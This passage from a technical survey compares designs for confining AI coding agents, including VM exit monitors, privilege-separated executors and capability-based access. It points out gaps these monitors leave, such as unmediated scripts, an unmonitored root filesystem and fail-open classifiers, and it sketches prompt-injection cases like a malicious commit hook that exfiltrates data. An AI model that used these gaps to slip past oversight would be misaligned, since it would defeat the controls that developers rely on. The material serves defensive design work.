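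The control channel, the simplest of the three, is the agent's terminal, connected to the host through vsock. The developer's task arrives through it as the command that starts the agent, and the agent's answer returns through it. Kairos doesn't hold back this text, because Hempel and colleagues exclude harm caused by the answer alone from their threat model.

### How the guarantees follow

Hempel and colleagues write σ for the trace and obs(σ) for the sequence of effects that others can observe, in order of release. For each new effect, the monitor applies a decision function, δ, to the effect and the whole trace before it. The result is release, refuse or defer. A written policy settles most effects, and a language model or a person decides the deferred ones. An effect enters obs(σ) only on release, and Hempel and colleagues define it as irreversible from that moment. The three guarantees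 of confinement then follow:

1. Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor. The machine has no other channels, so δ has been applied to everything in obs(σ).
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, since irreversibility begins with entry into obs(σ), and release comes first.
3. A refused effect never becomes observable outside, since it never enters obs(σ).

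The derivation is short because the definitions already contain most of the argument. *Stop Means Stop* considers a similar objection, that its proof shows only that a gate enforcing certain properties enforces them. It replies that the real premise is that every effect reaches the gate in time, which depends on how the system is built and which the paper doesn't claim to prove. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* likewise limits its theorem to effects that reach the monitor before execution. Kairos depends on the same premise, but has the advantage that an operator can check it by inspecting the virtual machine's devices and firewall, without knowing anything about the agent.

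On the network channel, mitmproxy by default connects to the destination and reads its certificate before it has received the request. If the monitor then refuses the request, the server never receives the contents, but it has already registered a connection. This violates the third guarantee, taken literally. The operator can turn off the certificate lookup, and mitmproxy has a "lazy" setting that delays outside connections as long as possible. Hempel and colleagues' paper doesn't state which settings the prototype uses. Checking the host's name before any outside connection would prevent connections to forbidden hosts, but a forbidden request to a permitted host could still cause one.

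### Holding an effect while the agent works

A monitor that can only allow or refuse has to decide as soon as a request arrives, often with too little information. Suppose the agent is following a setup guide in the repository and tries to install a hook that runs before each commit. Many projects use such hooks to check formatting, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. But if the monitor allows the hook and it later turns out to be malicious, the hook is already in the developer's repository.

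Kairos can postpone the decision. The agent installs the hook in the staging layer and continues. When the agent commits the repair, the hook runs inside the virtual machine. If the hook tries to send out sensitive data, the monitor refuses the request, and the attempt is evidence for discarding the hook as well. In support, Hempel and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that a monitor that can suppress an action and insert it later can enforce strictly more properties than one that can only let a program continue or stop it. However, the extra time helps only if the harmful behaviour appears before the task ends, so a hook that does nothing suspicious until a month later would look like a harmless one.

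How the monitor holds an effect depends on what the effect changes.

| Effect | What the monitor does | What the agent gets in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Stages the change in the upper layer | The merged view, which includes the change |
| A request that changes something on a server, such as a POST | Stalls the request at the proxy | A stub, which is a stand-in for the server's response |
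| A request that fetches something (GET) | Decides before sending it | Nothing until the decision |

Staging a file is almost invisible to the agent. The agent can reopen the source file, see its fix and run the tests on it, while the developer's copy stays unchanged. Stalling a request works if the agent needs to know only that the request succeeded.

The package download can't be postponed in this way. The tests need the package's actual code, which the monitor can't supply, so the agent has to wait while the monitor decides with the evidence it has at that point. Sorting requests by method only approximates which ones can be postponed. When the agent opens a pull request, the code host normally returns the new pull request's number, and a stub can't contain a number that the host hasn't assigned yet.

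After the first deferral, the agent's later actions may depend on a staged file or a stub. Kairos therefore holds the first deferred effect and those that follow as a group, called a speculative scope. The monitor must release or refuse the group before any held effect, or anything derived from a stub, leaves the machine. It releases the group by merging the staged files into the working directory and sending the stalled requests, or refuses it by discarding both, using a log of each file's earlier contents.

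The monitor can't rewind the agent itself, because that would require access to the model's context. After a refusal, the context may still contain a stub for a request that never went out. Kairos therefore sends the agent a list of the withheld effects and an instruction to continue with the rest of the task. In one benchmark, tasks that continued after one withheld effect kept 90% of their utility, but those with two or more kept only 62%.

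In the repair, the monitor might defer the upload of the commit. The proxy then holds the upload and returns a stub, and the agent opens the pull request. When this second POST request arrives, the monitor must first decide on the upload. If it releases the upload, the code host receives the commit before the request that refers to it. If it refuses, the commit never reaches the code host, and the agent gets the notice instead.

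The prototype can keep only one group open at a time because an overlay has a single writable layer. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes BranchFS, a filesystem without this restriction. BranchFS gives each line of work its own copy-on-write workspace, and workspaces can be nested. It is meant for agents that try several solutions at once and keep one, so the first workspace to commit invalidates its siblings. A security monitor may need to release several held effects, so nested workspaces would probably suit it better than parallel ones.

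Brown warns that changing the lower layer, here the repository, while the overlay is mounted leads to undefined behaviour. The developer therefore shouldn't edit the repository during the run, and the monitor should unmount the overlay before it merges the agent's staged changes into the repository.

### What mediation costs

Hempel and colleagues timed the file channel with a loop that created a 4 KB file, wrote to it, forced the data onto the disk, read it and deleted it. They ran 200 cycles and repeated the test three times. Kairos added an average of 9.62 ms per cycle, or about 1.9 ms for each of the five operations. They also sent 50 permitted network requests, and the proxy added an average of 1.15 ms to each.

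Hempel and colleagues call this delay negligible next to the time a model takes for each step. That is convincing for the agent's own reads and writes, since it makes only a few between model calls. But a test suite that performed 10,000 file operations in the repository would take about 19 seconds longer, at 1.9 ms each. The real figure could be much lower, because the 1.9 ms average includes forcing data onto the disk, which test suites rarely do. Libraries installed elsewhere in the virtual machine avoid the delay because they don't pass through the file channel. Hempel and colleagues didn't measure a complete coding task, so their results don't show how much slower the repair would be.

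A language model has to judge the effects that the policy leaves undecided. In the benchmarks, these calls increased token use, the amount of text the models process, by 17.7% in normal runs and by 33.6% under attack.

### What the operator has to trust

The first assumption is that the virtual machine has no exits other than the monitored ones. Kairos gives the machine a network connection and relies on a firewall rule to redirect all outgoing traffic, so a mistake in that rule could open an unmonitored exit. Removing the network interface and connecting the machine to the proxy through a socket would make such a mistake less likely. A second shared folder would also break the assumption.

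The host and the monitor must also work correctly. They include the host's kernel with its overlay code, the program that runs the virtual machine, the process that serves the files, and the proxy. Hempel and colleagues assume, but don't demonstrate, that all this is small enough to check, as Anderson required. A Linux kernel alone is far larger than the supervisor Anderson judged too large.

Hempel and colleagues' attack experiments don't test the boundary either. The benchmarks simulate files, messages and bank accounts in memory, so the researchers connected the monitor's decision code to the simulated tools through an adapter, without a virtual machine. The results show only how the monitor decides, so the case for confinement still depends on the design and its assumptions.

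The operator also has to trust the model provider, because Kairos decrypts and logs traffic to the provider but always releases it. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the need for this trust.

Finally, Kairos does not mediate the virtual machine's root filesystem, which contains the agent's installed tools and credentials. The agent can read those credentials and alter those tools without producing an event, though it still has to go through the proxy to use either on an outside server. If the operator keeps the same virtual machine for the next task, an altered tool remains in place, and the monitor has no record of the change. The operator can avoid this by starting every task from a fresh image. Credential injection would keep the access token for the pull request out of the machine.

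## The case for a model that only proposes actions

A monitor at the exits of a virtual machine receives a write to some path or a POST request to some server, and has to infer what the agent was doing. Other designs make the agent state what it wants done by splitting it into two processes. The first runs the model and can only send typed requests, which are messages of a few fixed kinds, such as "read this file" or "open a pull request", with named fields. The second decides whether to allow each request, carries out the ones it allows and returns the results. This second process doesn't hold the conversation, so misleading the model doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the process that acts.

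Programmers used this division long before language models, to protect servers from bugs in their own code.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is widely used software for logging in to another computer over a network. Its server needs administrator rights for as long as a connection lasts, for example to prove its identity with a secret key and to create terminals for users. It also has to process data from strangers on the internet. When one process did both jobs, a bug in the code that handled this data could give a stranger control of the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) how they separated the two jobs.

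For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process, which handles all the network traffic. The child switches to an otherwise unused user account and makes an empty directory the root of its file tree, so it can't open any of the machine's files. A single socket connects it to the monitor. When the child needs an operation that requires privilege, it sends a short message with a number that identifies the type of request. The monitor looks up this number in a table of permitted requests and performs the operation itself if the table allows it.

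The permitted requests change as the login proceeds. At first, the child may request only the parameters of a key exchange and a signature. After the exchange, it may request only a check of whether a user name is valid. It may request that the monitor verify a password only after that check. If the child sends a request that isn't permitted at that stage, the monitor shuts down.

The child never receives the server's secret key. It sends the monitor a hash (a short fingerprint) of the values exchanged so far, and the monitor returns a signature. An attacker who takes over the child may obtain a signature, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The credential injection described earlier protects the developer's access token in the same way.

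The monitor also has a record of whether the user has logged in, because it checked the password itself. According to Provos and colleagues, a sandbox around the whole server can't detect this, so it has to permit everything a logged-in user might need, even while an attacker who never logged in controls the process. This is an early version of the argument for typed requests, since the monitor, unlike a system-call filter, can follow the progress of the task.

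Splitting OpenSSH into a privileged monitor and unprivileged processes let about two thirds of the code, including external libraries, run without privilege. The monitor had 900 lines. Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws that had given attackers administrator rights, one of them in an external library, and concluded that the split would have contained all five. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the measurement error. OpenSSH now requires privilege separation.

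An attacker who controls the child can still send malformed requests to look for a bug in the monitor, so the code that receives them needs an especially careful audit. The split also protects less after login, when the child runs with all the user's rights. That is reasonable for OpenSSH, because the user is entitled to those rights. But a coding agent is in a comparable position for its whole run, working on the developer's own files and running commands for her.

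### Why the mediator should open the file itself

Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) used a similar division in *Ostia*, a sandbox for ordinary programs. Most sandboxes of the time, including an earlier one of their own, filtered system calls. The kernel paused a call, an outside monitor allowed or denied it, and the kernel then executed the call or returned an error.

Filtering is open to the race between check and use described earlier because one program checks the request and another grants the access. Garfinkel and colleagues' earlier sandbox copied the call's arguments into the kernel before the check. This kept the arguments from changing, but the folders they refer to could still change. They therefore regard such races as a fundamental property of filtering.

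Ostia delegates the whole operation to the mediator:

1. The sandboxed program tries to open a file. An addition to the kernel, about 200 lines long, blocks every call that would open a file or socket directly.
2. A library loaded into the program sends the request to the mediator instead.
3. The mediator checks the request against the policy and opens the file itself.
4. The mediator passes the program a descriptor, a number through which a process uses a file that is already open. The program can then read or write the file without asking again.

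The program can't alter the message after sending it, and the mediator controls how the file is opened. The mediator could open the file first, check which file it got, and only then pass on the descriptor, which keeps referring to that file even if the name later points to another. Delegation doesn't rule out races by itself, because a badly written mediator could check a name and then open it in a separate step. But that bug would be in the mediator's own code, where its programmers can fix it.

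The library runs inside the untrusted program, which may tamper with it. Tampering doesn't weaken the sandbox, because the kernel still blocks the direct route. Sandlock's supervisor also relies on delegation when it makes a network connection on the installer's behalf.

### What the type of a request tells the mediator

Ostia's mediator still receives low-level requests, such as opening a certain file for writing. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) has the model submit a higher-level statement of intent instead. In its system for managing cloud servers, a request has four fields: action type, target, parameters and justification. One example is a request to terminate the server "Node-A7x" because of memory exhaustion. A rule about terminating servers can apply to this request directly, whereas a mediator that received a shell command would first have to determine what the command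 does.

For the developer's pull request, the fields could be the repository, the branch, the title and the changed files. The mediator could then allow pull requests only to that repository, and only with changes to source files. A monitor at the network exit of a virtual machine would instead receive the same action as one or more POST requests in the code host's own format. It could decode that format, but somebody would have to write and maintain a decoder for each service.

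A request's type is trustworthy if the executor, the part that carries out requests, does exactly what the type describes. When the model asks to read a file, the executor reads that file and does nothing else, so the model gains nothing by mislabelling the request. The model's justification for the request has no such safeguard. He and Yu check it against measurements. For example, they reject a request to terminate a server for high processor load if the load is only 15%. This check catches a confused model, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who gives a reason that fits the measurements.

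### Parallax

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies privilege separation to a personal agent that runs on its user's computer. Fokou requires that one system reason about actions and another execute them, and that neither be able to do both.

The agent process holds the conversation, sends it to the model and receives the model's tool calls. It has no access to the filesystem, and on the network it can reach only the model provider and the engine, a trusted process that decides whether to allow each tool call. If the engine approves a call, it opens the file, runs the command or sends the web request. The two processes share no memory and communicate through gRPC, a common system for calling a fixed set of functions in another program. None of these functions lets the agent process inspect or change how the engine decides.

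Fokou assumes that an attacker may control the whole agent process, not just the model's output, so the engine must withstand any message that process could send. The engine consults a separate language model about some requests, so "unable to reason" is an overstatement. That model receives only the request's type and content and has no tools.

A process boundary gives little protection if the sandbox around the agent process is set up wrongly. Each time it starts, before first calling the model, the agent process tries four actions that should fail: writing a file on the host, reading a known file there, connecting to an unauthorised address and accessing the engine's process. If any attempt succeeds, the system refuses to start. These probes would catch a common failure that otherwise goes unnoticed, in which an operator wrongly believes the agent is sandboxed. However, they test only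 four routes, and only at the start of a session.

The engine also has to protect its own files. The rules for this are compiled into the engine, so no setting can switch them off, and the engine applies them before the operator's policy. The agent can't read or write the engine's settings, log or database. It can read certain files that define its identity but can't change them. The engine resolves symbolic links before it applies these rules, and it searches shell commands for the files they would write to.

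Another program on the computer might pose as the agent and send requests to the engine. To prevent this, the engine gives the agent process a random 128-bit token at startup and accepts messages only from a process that presents it. This addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that a system identify the source of each request. It doesn't help against a misled model, because that model's requests come from the real agent process and carry a valid token.

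The agent can hand parts of a task to child agents. Each child runs in its own sandboxed process with its own token, and the engine checks its requests as strictly as the parent's. A child receives a task description but not the parent's conversation, and it can't contact other children or start children of its own. If an attacker misleads one child through a downloaded document, the attacker doesn't automatically gain control of the others, although the child's answer may carry misleading text back to the parent.

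Parallax also limits which tools are presented to the model. The main agent starts with a single tool for loading others and loads only the groups it needs. Because this loading happens inside the agent process, it restricts a misled model but not an attacker who controls the process and writes messages to the engine directly, unless the engine also tracks what has been loaded.

The operator's policy has three lists, which the engine applies in order: requests to refuse, to examine further and to allow. A sample policy blocks reading, writing or deleting anything in the folder where SSH keys are usually stored. A request to read a key there fails in under a millisecond, whatever led the model to send it. The sample policy allows reads in the workspace and sends shell commands for further examination, first by pattern rules and a small classifier. Fokou reports that the complete system blocked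 277 of 280 harmful requests he sent it directly.

Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file, it saves a copy so that the user can undo the change. Kairos keeps a change out of the working directory until the monitor approves it. Saving copies is simpler and doesn't require an overlay filesystem, but the harm may occur before anyone restores the file, and restoring it can't bring back data that has already left the machine.

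The engine is large, with the validator, the code that executes every kind of action, the snapshot system and a web server all running in one process. Fokou lists this "single trust anchor" as a limitation because every protection fails if an attacker compromises the engine. OpenSSH's designers kept most of its complicated code out of the privileged part, whereas in Parallax a flaw in the browser automation code could expose the validator.

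The engine also does not always fail closed. An error in any check blocks the request, as Fokou requires. But users have to download the classifier separately, and if it is missing at start-up, the engine logs one warning and continues with the pattern rules alone.

### AgentKernel and Sovereign Agentic Loops

In Parallax, the agent process contacts the model provider directly, so the engine doesn't check the text sent over this connection. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places a mediator on the model connection too. Its agents reach the outside only through three interfaces, called adapters, for the model, tools and stored memory. The model adapter can label and filter text from a web page before the model reads it. The storage adapter matters because an instruction that an outsider plants in the agent's memory can influence sessions weeks later.

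AgentKernel combines permissions from several parties by taking only what all of them allow:

*S*<sub>eff</sub> = *S*<sub>dev</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ops</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ctx</sub>

Here *S*<sub>dev</sub> is what the software's developer declares, *S*<sub>ops</sub> what the operator grants and *S*<sub>ctx</sub> what the current context permits. Suppose a test tool's developer declares that it may use the repository and any host on the internet, the operator grants the repository and the package registry, and the context for running tests permits only the repository. The tool can then use only the repository. If one of the three sets is too broad, a stricter one still limits the result. A child agent's permissions must also be a subset of its parent's.

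Zou and colleagues acknowledge that AgentKernel's trusted computing base isn't small, even though its three adapters are narrow. It includes a remote registry that certifies agents, a local service that holds their signing keys, the adapters and part of the operating system's kernel. Whoever deploys AgentKernel must also ensure that the agent has no other route to the model, the tools or the storage. Without a sandbox that closes those routes, an adapter is no stronger than a proxy address in an environment variable. Zou and colleagues state the properties their system should have, but haven't yet formally proved that it has them.

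He and Yu use credentials to close the other routes. Only their control plane, which corresponds to the engine in Parallax, holds credentials that can change anything in the cloud. If it approves a request, it creates a token with the rights for that action, which expires when the action is complete. A program that reached the cloud service by another route would have no valid token, so the service would refuse its request. This works well for remote services but not for local files, because a program running as the developer needs no token to open her private key.

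The model in this system doesn't even learn the servers' real names. The control plane replaces account numbers and addresses with temporary labels such as "Node-A7x" and translates them back after approving a request. The decision itself combines two checks:

*E* = *E*<sub>policy</sub> ∧ *E*<sub>consistency</sub>

*E*<sub>policy</sub> is 1 if the request complies with the written rules, and *E*<sub>consistency</sub> is 1 if its justification fits the observed state. The control plane executes a request only if *E* = 1. He and Yu conclude that every executed action had an approved request. As with Kairos, this follows almost directly from the assumption that all changes go through the control plane. They also assume that the recorded context contains everything needed to judge whether a request is safe, which would be hard to defend for the developer's one sentence about a failing test.

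He and Yu tested their prototype on 10,000 simulated cloud operations, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. The written rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe operations, and the consistency check blocked the other 175. Every unsafe operation therefore either broke a written rule or contradicted the measurements, so the test did not cover harmful operations that do neither.

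| | Parallax | AgentKernel | Sovereign Agentic Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A personal agent on the user's computer | Agents built with any framework | Managing cloud servers |
| What closes other routes | A sandbox around the agent process, with probes at start-up | Whatever the operator sets up | Only the control plane has credentials |
| Connection to the model | The agent process contacts the provider | Through an adapter | The model receives a disguised description of the servers |
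| Code that the agent writes | Runs with the engine's access | Runs under a list of permitted resources | Not among the requests; the model names a defined action |

### When the executor runs the agent's code

Running a test suite, unlike terminating a server, is not a well-defined action. The next table applies Parallax's sample policy to the repair, assuming that the repository is the workspace and the private key is in the SSH folder.

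| Step | Typed request | Policy decision | What the engine can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Read a file in the repository | Allow | The whole action |
| Read the private key | Read a file in the SSH folder | Refuse | The whole action |
| Save the repair | Write a file in the repository | Examine further | The path and the new text |
| Download the package | Run the installer | Examine further | The command, but not the package's code |
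| Run the tests | Run the test command | Examine further | The command, but not the tests' code |
| Open the pull request | Send a web request to the code host | Examine further | The destination and the content |

The test command looks harmless and is what the developer would have typed herself. Once the engine approves it, the tests run with the engine's access to the computer. As with the tool rules in Claude Code, the rule that protects the private key doesn't cover a script that opens the key file.

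Fokou concedes this and calls it "script content opacity". The engine checks the writing of a script as a file write and its execution as a command, but never checks what the script will do. The protections compiled into the engine have the same gap, because they apply to requests and a running script can change files without sending one. The saved copies have this gap too, because the engine makes them before its own destructive actions and gets no warning before a script's.

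Parallax isolates the model's loop program, which only passes messages, but runs unknown code in the part with full access to the host. This is a serious objection to the design, because running unknown code is the dangerous step. Kairos runs both the loop program and the tests inside the virtual machine.

The sensitivity labels in Parallax help a little. The engine labels data when it reads a file, and a script that contains text from a confidential file inherits the label. A new script that only opens the file contains none of its text, so it gets no label. Fokou suggests tracking which files the agent has written and examining them before they run. But during a repair the agent repeatedly edits the code and runs the tests, so nearly every test run would require an examination. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, could find some suspicious code, but it can't predict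 everything that an arbitrary program will do.

### Confining the executor as well

The better reply is to treat the code that the executor runs as untrusted too. AgentKernel does this with eBPF, a Linux mechanism that runs small checking programs inside the kernel. Before a tool starts, a privileged service works out which files and network addresses the tool needs for this request and installs the list in the kernel. The list applies to the tool and every process it starts. A test that tries to open the private key would fail, because the list for running tests doesn't include the key.

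AgentKernel can use the meaning of a request to set limits on system calls. If the agent asks to run tests, for example, the mediator can withhold network access, which it would have to grant for a download. Zou and colleagues claim that no process can go beyond its list, whatever its code does. That holds only if the kernel stops a forbidden call before it takes effect. They also describe the service as pausing processes that violate the list, which would be too late if the data had already left. Their method depends on Linux, and other operating systems would need an equivalent.

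An operator could achieve much the same with the sandboxes described earlier, by giving the tests a separate disposable machine, called a worker here. The repair would then proceed as follows:

1. The model process asks for source files. The mediator opens them and returns their text.
2. It asks for the package by name and version. The mediator downloads the package from the registry but doesn't run any of its code.
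3. It sends the corrected source text, and the mediator saves it in a copy of the repository.
4. It asks for a test run. The mediator starts a microVM that contains this copy and the package, but no network interface, token or private key. It returns the test output and deletes the machine.
5. It asks for a pull request. The mediator takes the source files that the model process changed, checks that no others have changed, adds the access token and sends them to the code host.

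The mediator must never run code from the repository. When it creates the commit, for example, it has to disable hooks, which the agent may have edited. Landlock rules could keep the mediator from reading the private key as well, so a mistake in its policy wouldn't expose the key.

With this arrangement, the tests can do anything inside the worker. Their output still reaches the model and may contain a prompt injection, but a misled model can only send more typed requests. Third-party tools need the same isolation. Parallax checks a call before forwarding it to one of these tools, but the tool then runs its own code, and Zou and colleagues explicitly list malicious tools that pass this kind of check as a threat.

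Even if the worker needs a virtual machine, the split still keeps the package's code away from the conversation, the loop program and the credentials for the model. In Kairos, all of these share a machine with that code. The split also lets the mediator judge a pull request as a pull request.

The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain an executor for every type of request. The agent must also be built to send such requests, so an operator can't simply use a closed-source agent that expects its own shell and files. Real projects need more than the five steps above. Some tests require a database or a connection to another service, and a developer in a hurry might add a request type that runs any command with network access. The agent could then do most of its work through that type, and the mediator would again have to evaluate raw network requests.

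## The case for granting access by capability

A typed request still identifies resources by name. A request to read a file, for example, can contain any path on the disk, so the mediator has to check that path against its policy. The operator can avoid many of these checks by giving the agent references to the few things its task needs, and no way to name anything else.

### Ambient authority

A program usually opens a file with a call like this:

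```
open("/home/dev/project/dates.js", O_RDONLY)
```

When a program opens a file to read it, the call gives the kernel the file's name and a request for read access, but nothing to show that the program is entitled to the file. The kernel checks the user's identity instead, so an agent running as a developer can open her private key with the same kind of call. This is called ambient authority, because the program can exercise any of the user's rights just by naming a resource.

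*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes coding agents as an example of the confused deputy, a program that misuses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The agent's loop program has the developer's rights, but the model chooses which names the program applies them to. An outsider who can influence that choice can therefore use the developer's rights.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. A simple example is the descriptor that the kernel returns for an open file, which is a number that points to an entry in a table that the process can't edit. If the process invents a number, it gets either an error or a file that it already had open. Ostia's mediator relied on this when it opened files itself and passed on the descriptors. FreeBSD, a relative of Linux, has a mode called Capsicum in which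 a process can't look up files by global path and has to use the descriptors it receives.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

In the object-capability model, every program and resource is an object, and an object can affect another only by sending a message through a reference to it. Dennis and Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966, and *LACUNA* (2026), a design for agents that write code, still uses the word in their sense. An object can obtain a reference in four ways:

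1. Initial conditions: it holds the reference when the system starts. For the repair, the operator gives the agent a reference to the repository.
2. Parenthood: when an object creates another, it receives the only reference to it. The agent might create a test runner.
3. Endowment: the creator can give the new object any of its own references. The agent might give the test runner access to the repository.
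4. Introduction: an object with references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. Once the package has arrived, the agent can introduce the test runner to it.

These rules limit what the agent can ever reach. Parenthood adds only objects that didn't exist before, while endowment and introduction only copy references that some object already holds. The agent and every object connected to it by a chain of references, in either direction, form a group. If no object in the group holds a reference to the private key at the start, no number of these steps can bring one in. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's code, so it holds for anything the model writes.

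In practice, the limit also depends on a few trusted objects. The repository object has to read the real disk, which also stores the key, so the agent is indirectly connected to the key. The agent can't use that connection because the repository object has no method that reaches outside its folder. Programmers call it attenuation when an object with broad access offers others only a narrow part of it. The operator has to check the repository object's code, but not the agent's.

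### Less for the policy to refuse

The strongest argument for capabilities is that an agent can't request a resource it has no reference to, so the operator doesn't need a rule to refuse the request. Cloudflare's *Security model* applies this to Workers, the small programs that customers run on the company's servers: "No API means no access." Workers have no function for opening local files, so nobody has to list the files they may open. If Cloudflare added private folders, it would give each Worker a Directory object that can open files and subfolders but can't go up to the parent folder.

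The argument also applies to network access. Suppose an agent should be able to post in one chat room and do nothing else there. Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, point out that a proxy would have to fully interpret every request to the chat service, including any headers and parameters that might change its meaning. They find it easier to write a small interface with only the permitted functions. Varda (2025), in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers*, calls the capability model "so much easier than trying to filter traffic". He designed Workers, so he is not neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on his product. A developer writing a small interface has to understand only the functions it offers, rather than everything the service accepts.

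The operator still has to decide which references to hand out. Bouras and colleagues automated this decision in CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before the agent reads any file contents, a model uses the developer's request and the project's file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as the upper limit on the agent's permissions. The main agent then delegates parts of the task to other agents, each with a subset of these permissions. An agent that only runs tests has no permission to edit source code, so misleading test output can't make it change that code with its editing tool.

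Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five Python repair tasks, with instructions injected in five kinds of places. The injected action took place in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three alternatives, which gave agents ambient authority or a single shared policy. CapScope completed 68 repairs and the alternatives 68 to 72, so the protection had little effect on repairs in this small set of tasks. The researchers say CapScope isn't an object-capability system, because its agents still write paths and commands as text, which the host compares with a table of permissions. The experiment therefore supports giving each agent few permissions, but doesn't show whether unforgeable references would add anything.

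### Isolates and named bindings

A language runtime, the software that executes programs in a particular language, can enforce the object-capability rules for any code it runs. For example, a component in WebAssembly, a compact program format, can call only the outside functions that it lists as imports and that its host supplies.

Cloudflare's Workers run in isolates, separate instances of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. V8 prevents code in one isolate from accessing memory outside that isolate. According to Varda and colleagues, an isolate starts in a few milliseconds, around 100 times faster than a typical container, and needs only a few megabytes of memory. An operator can therefore start a new isolate for each piece of code the model writes and discard it afterwards.

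A trusted program, the loader, starts the isolate and gives it bindings, which are references with names. Cloudflare's *Bindings* uses a chat room as its example:

1. The loader defines a type of object with one method, which posts a message.
2. It creates such an object for a particular room and stores the room's name and the secret access key with it.
3. It passes the isolate a stub, a reference to this object, under the name CHAT_ROOM.
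4. When the agent's code posts a message, the call goes back to the loader, which adds the key and sends the message to the chat service.

The agent's code can't select another room or read the key. Stubs have no global identifier, so the model can't write text that refers to one, and the isolate can use only the stubs it receives. The loader is the mediator because it carries out every call.

Network access needs a separate setting. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* warns that unless the operator turns it off, a new isolate inherits the loader's network access, which usually covers the whole public internet. The agent's code can then ignore its narrow bindings and contact any server. Cloudflare's *Egress control* recommends blocking the internet and granting specific capabilities through bindings as the most secure design. If the code needs existing libraries that send ordinary web requests,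 the operator can route those requests through the loader, but then has to filter traffic again.

### The repair with three capabilities

Suppose the agent has already found the mistake in the source code. It could then complete the repair with this program:

```
function repair(repo, registry, pulls) {
  const source = repo.read("dates.js");
  repo.write("dates.js", source.replace("day - 1", "day"));
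  const library = registry.download();
  const result = runTests(repo.readOnly(), library);
  if (result.passed) {
    pulls.open("Fix the failing date test", repo.changes());
  }
}
```

The three capabilities are in the first line. `repo` gives access to the files in the repository. `registry` can download one version of one package. The operator chose both when she created the reference, so the download takes no name. `pulls` can open pull requests in one repository on the code host, and the mediator adds the access token. The helper `runTests` runs the tests in the same restricted language and gives them only the two objects in its brackets, so the tests can read the repository but can't change it or use the network.

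The program can contain the private key's path as text, but it can't use that path to open the key because it has no general function for opening files. It could pass the path to `repo.read`, but that function looks only inside the repository's folder and would report that no such file exists. The mediator's code for `repo` must enforce this limit, including for paths that lead to parent folders and for symbolic links.

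Secrets inside the repository are less safe. If a configuration file there contains a password, the program can read it through `repo` and leak it by putting it in the pull request's description through `pulls`, even though both references work as intended. Object capabilities limit which resources a program can reach, but by themselves they don't limit how it moves data between those resources.

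### Capabilities in the types of a program

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses a compiler to control how data moves as well. The agent acts by submitting programs in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, whose compiler can record in a value's type which capabilities the value retains. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that could use an undeclared capability.

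The operator marks certain folders as classified. When the agent's program reads a file there, it receives the text in a sealed container. It can apply a function to the text only if the function's type shows that the function holds no capabilities, and the result stays in the container. For example, the program could count the passwords in a file but couldn't put the passwords or their number in a pull request. If it prints the container, the model receives only asterisks, while the user can read the content in her own terminal. To summarise classified text, the program can call a separate, trusted model, whose answer is also sealed.

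The compiler also limits how long the agent can keep a capability. A program requests access to a folder for a particular block of code, and the compiler rejects the program if the reference to the folder could outlast the block. Holding a capability takes the place of a fresh check of the user's rights, so it carries the risk that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembered decisions, and the time limit reduces that risk.

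Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using injected text or user messages to try to make the agent reveal secrets. No secrets appeared in the agent's output when they were sealed in containers. Without the containers, secrets appeared in 2 trials with one model and 11 with the other. The restricted language did little harm to the agent's ordinary work. On 300 real software issues, one model resolved 41.7% by writing Scala and 43.3% with standard tools, a gap of five issues that could easily be chance.

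### CaMeL's labels

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google DeepMind, also controls where data can go, but does so while the program runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design:

1. A privileged model receives the trusted task and writes a plan for it in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the plan and makes all tool calls. It stores the results in variables and doesn't show them to the privileged model.
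3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Its answer becomes the value of another variable.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others takes on their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

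A prompt injection in a source file may mislead the quarantined model, but it can only change the value of a variable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the interpreter follows, but can't add a new one. The labels protect the data itself. If a plan did read the private key, the key's label could name the developer as its only permitted reader. A policy could then refuse any pull request containing text computed from the key, because other people can read pull requests.

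Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, which they define as "tags assigned to each individual value" (quoted in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). A tag describes a value but doesn't give the plan access to anything, and a policy still has to check each call. CaMeL is therefore closer to systems that track information flow than to the object-capability model.

Writing the whole plan first lets a program check it before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a diagram of possible steps and search it for sequences that break a rule. For the repair, one rule might be that the agent never opens a pull request before running the tests. If the search finds a violation, the privileged model receives the offending sequence and can rewrite the plan. The method treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

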